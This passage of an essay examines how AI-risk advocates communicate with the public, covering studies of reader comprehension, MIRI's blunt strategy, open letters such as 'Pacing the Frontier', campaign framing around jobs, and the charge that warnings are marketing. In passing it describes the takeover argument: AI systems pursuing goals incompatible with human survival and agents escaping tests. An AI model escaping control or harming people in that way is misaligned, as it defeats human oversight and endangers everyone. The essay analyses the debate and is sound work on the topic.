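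Two of the studies came close to testing whether people understood what they read. AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood the argument, but doesn't report the answers. The answers would be hard to interpret anyway, since people often think they have understood something when they haven't. Hou and colleagues gave their readers nine multiple-choice questions, but mainly to exclude people who hadn't read carefully. Most of the questions for the danger group tested memory, such as what Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016. One asked what "goal drift" means, which is closer to testing understanding, but a reader could answer it correctly without knowing why goal drift might lead to catastrophe.

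Research on speakers suggests the task would be difficult. *Why They Disagree*, the study of Lex Fridman's podcast, used several language models to extract the arguments, and two people checked a sample covering thirty speakers. The models found 1,943 conclusions, each typically supported by about five premises. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated. Speakers stated more than 90% of their factual claims and forecasts, but left out 42.5% of their value premises and 39.7% of their definitions. Listeners therefore have to supply many of the value premises and definitions themselves, and more evidence about AI wouldn't settle those.

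Some of the missing premises are easy to guess. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues on the podcast that guaranteeing the safety of advanced AI would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. He leaves out the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, but most listeners could supply it. They might find it harder to notice that he is asking for a guarantee. Someone who would accept a very small risk could agree with everything he says about bugs and still not think the problem is hopeless.

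The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give people a short text about an AI takeover and a list of claims, then ask which claims the argument depends on. The list might include "AI systems will have goals that last beyond a single task", "AI systems will be conscious" and "the people who build AI want to harm others". The usual takeover argument depends only on the first. A reader who ticks the second has probably confused the argument with the plot of a film, and one who ticks the third may think that decent engineers are enough to keep everyone safe.

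As a second question, researchers could ask readers what would follow if one of the claims were false. Half the readers, chosen at random, could get a version of the text that states its premises, and the others an ordinary version of the same length. If stating the premises raised the share of correct answers from 40% to 55%, about 170 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The researchers could also ask readers to estimate the scenario's probability before and after reading, to see whether people who understand an argument better find it more or less convincing.

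## Informing and persuading

Suppose a charity tests two leaflets about AI risk. The first wins more signatures for its petition, and the second helps more readers explain what the argument depends on. The charity should print the first if it wants to persuade people and the second if it wants to inform them, even though some readers of the second will understand the argument and decide not to sign.

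Persuading people means trying to bring them to a belief or action the speaker has chosen, while informing them means giving them what they need to judge for themselves. The two aims often agree, because accurate information can be the best argument for a conclusion. They conflict when a true statement would reduce support for the speaker's position. For example, many AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 1% or less. A campaigner has a reason to leave that out, even though it would help people judge the risk for themselves.

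### Five rules for experts

In 2020 Blastland and colleagues published "Five rules for evidence communication", which came out of the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at Cambridge. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, summarise the rules roughly like this:

1. Inform, not persuade: help people make a choice without pushing them towards one option.
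2. Offer balance, not false balance: give the benefits and the costs, and acknowledge which way the evidence leans.
3. Disclose uncertainties.
4. State how good the evidence is.
5. Inoculate against misinformation: correct likely misunderstandings before they take hold.

Kerr and colleagues tested the rules together in two British experiments. The first compared a National Health Service text encouraging Covid vaccination with a longer text that gave trial results, side effects and unknowns. Readers trusted the two about equally and were about equally willing to be vaccinated. In the second, 1,034 people read either a case for a new nuclear power station, based on government documents, or a balanced version. Readers trusted the balanced text slightly more, 4.92 against 4.70 on a seven-point scale, but those who read the persuasive text were more in favour of the power station. Kerr and colleagues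 hadn't measured support beforehand, so it is unclear whether the persuasive text raised it or the balanced text lowered it.

In both experiments, people who started out doubtful trusted the balanced text more. This is relevant to anyone writing about AI for sceptics, although both persuasive texts promoted something rather than warning of a danger.

Following the fourth rule can make a message less persuasive. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* reports that people who read that the evidence for wearing eye protection against Covid was of low quality trusted the information less, and were less inclined to wear eye protection, than people who read that the evidence was of high quality. A campaigner who admits that her 10% is a personal judgement should expect to lose some support in the same way. The rule is still sound, because readers ought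 to rely less on weak evidence.

An expert can inform people and still tell them what she thinks. A surgeon can explain the risks of an operation, say how good the studies are, and add that she would have it herself. Kerr and colleagues note that a text could combine all the recommended information with an openly stated recommendation, though they didn't test such a text. *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool* adapts the five rules so that they can be used to judge policy recommendations in scientific studies.

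Some advice to people who work on AI risk starts from the aim of persuading. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that "inform people about AI risk" is too vague a goal because it identifies neither an audience nor an action. The review suggests informing people in order to motivate them to choose certain careers. This is sensible planning, but by that standard, outreach would fail with a student who understood the risks perfectly and chose an unrelated career.

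### MIRI's case for bluntness

MIRI says openly in its 2024 communications strategy that it wants to change minds. Its objective is to get the major powers to halt work on the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems worldwide. MIRI still wants smarter-than-human AI to exist eventually, once people know how to build it safely.

MIRI's strategy gives three reasons for speaking bluntly. First, other organisations already take the diplomatic approach, and MIRI believes that many of their staff privately share its view but water down the message in public. Second, audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Third, a shutdown is such a large request that only the full message could motivate it.

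MIRI refuses to offer a compromise because it expects the usual trading of concessions between legislators to weaken any AI law until it no longer works. It thinks legislators will pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they truly come to believe that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their children. In the meantime, it asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the rules and controls they would need to halt development later, but it says openly that it wants more than this.

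There is a good case for this candour even if MIRI is wrong about AI. A researcher who believes extinction is likely but talks in public only about "challenges" tells her listeners less about her views than she would by speaking bluntly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats such failures of communication as a risk in their own right. It cites an argument that climate scientists may systematically understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, and raises the question of whether AI researchers feel able to speak honestly to one another and the public.

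In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, Mitchell Howe, who joined MIRI as a writer in 2024, lists the rules he and his colleagues try to follow. They don't knowingly use weak arguments, they label conjecture as conjecture, and they ask for what they think is needed instead of starting with a larger request. Howe concludes that they are "barely in the persuasion business at all", because they show people the facts as they understand them and expect the conclusion to follow.

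This is hard to reconcile with the objective of convincing major powers. It would be fair if everyone agreed on the facts, but Howe's own examples show that they don't. His three examples are that water flows downhill, that a large enough pile of enriched uranium goes critical, and that powerful AI built with existing methods will have goals incompatible with human survival. The first two are settled physics. The third is a prediction that many AI researchers reject, and listing it with them makes it look equally certain.

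Some of Howe's readers raised a similar objection. One thought that overstating certainty had damaged the movement's credibility. He thought it more reasonable and effective to say that alignment might be very difficult, so nobody should build agents smarter than people without a very sound case that they are safe. Another thought that even if a misaligned AI took over completely, there was only a 25 to 50% chance that "we all die" would be a good description of the outcome. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, answered that MIRI doesn't claim to represent experts in general and is one voice among many.

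That answers a charge of dishonesty, since MIRI's staff say what they believe and put their name to it. But someone who reads only their view won't learn that others disagree, so a text can follow Howe's rules and still break Blastland and colleagues' second rule.

MIRI offers little evidence for its claim that only the full message will work, and it admits that it finds it hard to measure how well its channels work. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe describes many false starts in trying to be both approachable and precise. For 2025, the team planned to speak up in time even when it wasn't fully satisfied with its wording.

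### Saying less so that more people can sign

Joint statements follow the opposite strategy. Their organisers leave out whatever would stop people from signing, and hope that the list of names will carry the message. Three have drawn wide attention:

| Statement | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war | How likely extinction is, how it would happen and what to do |
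| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support | Which danger matters most, and whether anyone should ever build it |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development | Whether and when to use them |

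The omissions let people sign the statements for different reasons. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign the first and go on building more capable systems, because it contains nothing about stopping. The introduction to the second, from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, lists concerns from economic obsolescence to extinction. People who hope superintelligence will never exist could sign it, and so could people who look forward to a safe one.

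More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who endorses the letter, collects statements by signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thinks companies and countries must coordinate to slow down for humanity to survive. A third OpenAI signatory opposes stopping and looks forward to a galaxy shared with many superintelligences.

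Nate Soares of MIRI calls the letter soft-pedalling. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares replies that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, nobody would introduce the subject by saying the bridge could improve people's commutes. He also objects to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspects readers will think of AI agents escaping from tests, while some signatories mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous on purpose, but he thinks this was the right choice because a more explicit letter would have had fewer signatures.

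Leaving a premise unstated is harmless if the request doesn't depend on it. Ball and Gao can both want the tools for different reasons, and readers can find those reasons in the individual statements on the letter's website. But the extent of the danger matters to a government deciding how much money and diplomatic effort to put into those tools. If the letter's ambiguity leads an official to think of better-guarded tests when the signatories are thinking of human survival, it has misled her about what they believe, which is the evidence she most needed from them.

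The letter's shortness also made a simpler mistake easier. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) opens by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, and only then mentions the tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, got it right and quoted a policy expert who had talked to many signatories and said "they don't want a pause". One more sentence in the letter, such as "We disagree about whether AI development should slow down now", would have made CNN's mistake less likely. The letter would probably have lost few signatures by including it, because it is true of everyone who signed.

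The number of signatories also needs to be interpreted with care. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is important because some of the most senior researchers in the industry signed it. But it doesn't show what the other 96% of staff think, and many of them may never have been asked.

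### Leading with jobs and children

Because jobs came first and extinction last in their message test, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners mobilise people around everyday concerns such as work and children. They say this would make AI a bigger political issue and create "policy demand" for structural measures against AI risks. The team includes staff of the Seismic Foundation, a group that works on public awareness of AI.

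Campaigners often lead with a reason that isn't their main one, and often do so honestly. An environmental group might oppose a coal power station by talking about children with asthma, although its staff worry more about the climate. If the station closes, the children breathe cleaner air. The parents who joined the campaign get what they wanted and are no worse off because the group also had another reason.

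People can also support some AI rules for different reasons. A law that makes companies report serious incidents to a regulator could cover chatbots that harm teenagers as well as AI agents that break into other companies' computer systems. A parent who supports the law for the first reason has no reason to complain if a campaigner for it cares more about the second.

Suppose a campaigner collects signatures under the heading "Protect our jobs from AI", but states only in the small print that the petition is for a ban on training systems more powerful than today's. Under that ban, firms could still buy today's systems and use them to replace staff, so a call-centre worker who signed might lose her job anyway. Even if the campaigner believes everything he says about employment, he has let her think that the ban is mainly a way to protect jobs like hers.

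The jobs message is honest if its claims are true and the proposed rule would do a reasonable amount to address the problems it describes. Campaigners can check this by asking whether supporters would feel cheated if they learned the campaigner's main reason for wanting the rule. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy, but few people who sign a petition will have read it.

Even if a campaign is honest, people who join it because of jobs may accept a settlement about jobs. If a government offered retraining and better unemployment pay, much of the coalition could reasonably decide it had won and stop campaigning, with nothing done about extinction. This is close to MIRI's fear about compromise. But a campaign about extinction that nobody joins won't produce a law either. Nobody has tested whether concern about jobs turns into support for rules on extreme risks.

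### A different argument for each listener

ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* advises volunteers to begin with what the listener already cares about. They might compare AI to climate change for an environmentalist, to bridges and aircraft for someone concerned with public safety, or to facial recognition for someone worried about surveillance. They then move to near-term problems and, after that, to longer-term risks. ControlAI also tells volunteers to listen first, avoid jargon, admit uncertainty and not dismiss other concerns about AI.

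Choosing examples to suit the listener, as good teachers do, is fair as long as only the examples change. One test is whether the environmentalist and the engineer, comparing notes afterwards, would agree about what the volunteer believes. They would if they had heard different illustrations of the same claim. The surveillance example may fail this test because it concerns people using obedient machines to control other people, rather than a machine escaping control. A listener could leave worried about her government without realizing that the volunteer was worried about extinction.

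ControlAI's guidance on answering sceptics is weaker. It suggests acknowledging that the doubt is reasonable, "bridging" to the core message, and pointing out that the heads of AI companies are concerned. But if the listener has asked why a machine would want to harm anyone, a quotation from a chief executive doesn't answer the question. The recommended quotations also come only from people who are worried, so a listener who heard five of them would probably overestimate how far experts agree. One is Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong", which doesn't specify extinction.

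Volunteers can also describe the request as a modest one, for AI to meet the standard of proof society expects of any high-risk engineering. That standard means testing for a medical device, but it amounts to a ban on superintelligence for now if nobody yet knows how to prove that it is safe. ControlAI may well be right to want a ban, but a listener should hear both descriptions before writing to her representative.

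### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people suspect that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, gives a careful version of this charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the risks can be real, but argues that companies seeking enormous sums from investors need an enormously powerful technology to sell, and that warnings of doom are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Coxon gave an assurance that his warning was no marketing stunt, but a sincere warning could have the same effect.

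The words "intentional or not" make the charge fairer but weaker, because it now claims only that warnings attract customers and investors, whatever anyone's motives. Serazio offers no measurement of that effect. An obvious objection is that warnings also attract regulators and calls for a pause. Serazio has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and he describes their themes as empowerment and efficiency. The companies evidently don't think warnings of extinction sell subscriptions, although they may still impress investors.

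Other interests are easier to find. Big Technology points out that people who speak out against AI companies can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Companies may also want the government to slow the whole industry, because a firm that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that AI development may have to be paced to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. He could be sincere and still prefer a rule that binds his competitors.

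A listener who discovers a speaker's motive learns how much to rely on his word. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and that a chief executive would be 80% likely to issue a warning if it is and 40% likely if it isn't. When he warns her, her estimate should rise to about 18%. If she then decides that he would have said the same thing either way because it was good for business, her estimate should go back to 10%. It shouldn't fall below 10%, because a warning he would have given either way isn't evidence of safety.

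A speaker's motives make no difference to an argument that a listener can check. If the speaker explains that developers can't tell what goals a system has picked up in training, the listener can ask independent researchers whether that is true. Commercial motives also can't explain the origin of the AI takeover argument, because MIRI was making it long before there were chatbots to sell. The same scrutiny applies to reassurance, since an executive who tells a parliament that the fears are overblown has products to protect but may still be right.

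### Assumptions too familiar to state

Writers who don't mean to mislead anyone also leave out premises. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), suggests how this happens. It describes the people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines four places where that knowledge develops: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

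They ask readers to imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides to work on AI risk. She takes a job at a technology company and spends her evenings reading research on the same forums. Later she notices that this community is influencing companies, universities, journalists and governments.

In her first month, a researcher may argue about whether people who don't exist yet should count as much as people who do. By her fifth year, the people who advise her, fund her and review her work mostly agree that they should, so nobody asks her to defend the premise and she stops mentioning it. When she then writes a leaflet for people outside that group, she leaves the premise out without having decided to, unlike the organisations that privately agreed in 2019 how to discuss the value of the future.

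Ahmed and colleagues don't test whether the community's beliefs are true, and a close-knit group can be right. Its members also don't all agree. Carlsmith and Soares, for example, gave the same six premises very different probabilities. But people write down open disputes like theirs, and the premises they are most likely to leave out are the ones both sides accept. This fits the study of Lex Fridman's podcast, in which speakers left out value premises much more often than factual ones. It may also help explain why the assumption of a sudden jump to superintelligence went largely unexamined for so long.

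Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who worry about extinction left behind academia's problems, and perhaps some of its strengths, by building an intellectual community outside universities. Companies, university departments and critics of AI safety also have unspoken assumptions. For example, someone who has spent years documenting biased software may assume that present harms should come first and think this too obvious to mention.

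According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. The paper proposes a code requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims. This would expose mistakes in data and methods, but it would be less effective at exposing assumptions, because people can't disclose premises they have stopped noticing.

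Howe's recap describes a disagreement at MIRI in 2024 over how to explain its argument about AI risk. Senior staff knew how clever people in their own circle tend to misunderstand the argument, while the new writers had experience explaining hard ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work. Gretta Duleba, who managed the team, set out the structure of the argument and then had long conversations with people who had heard a lot, a little or nothing about AI risk, to find out how they responded to it.
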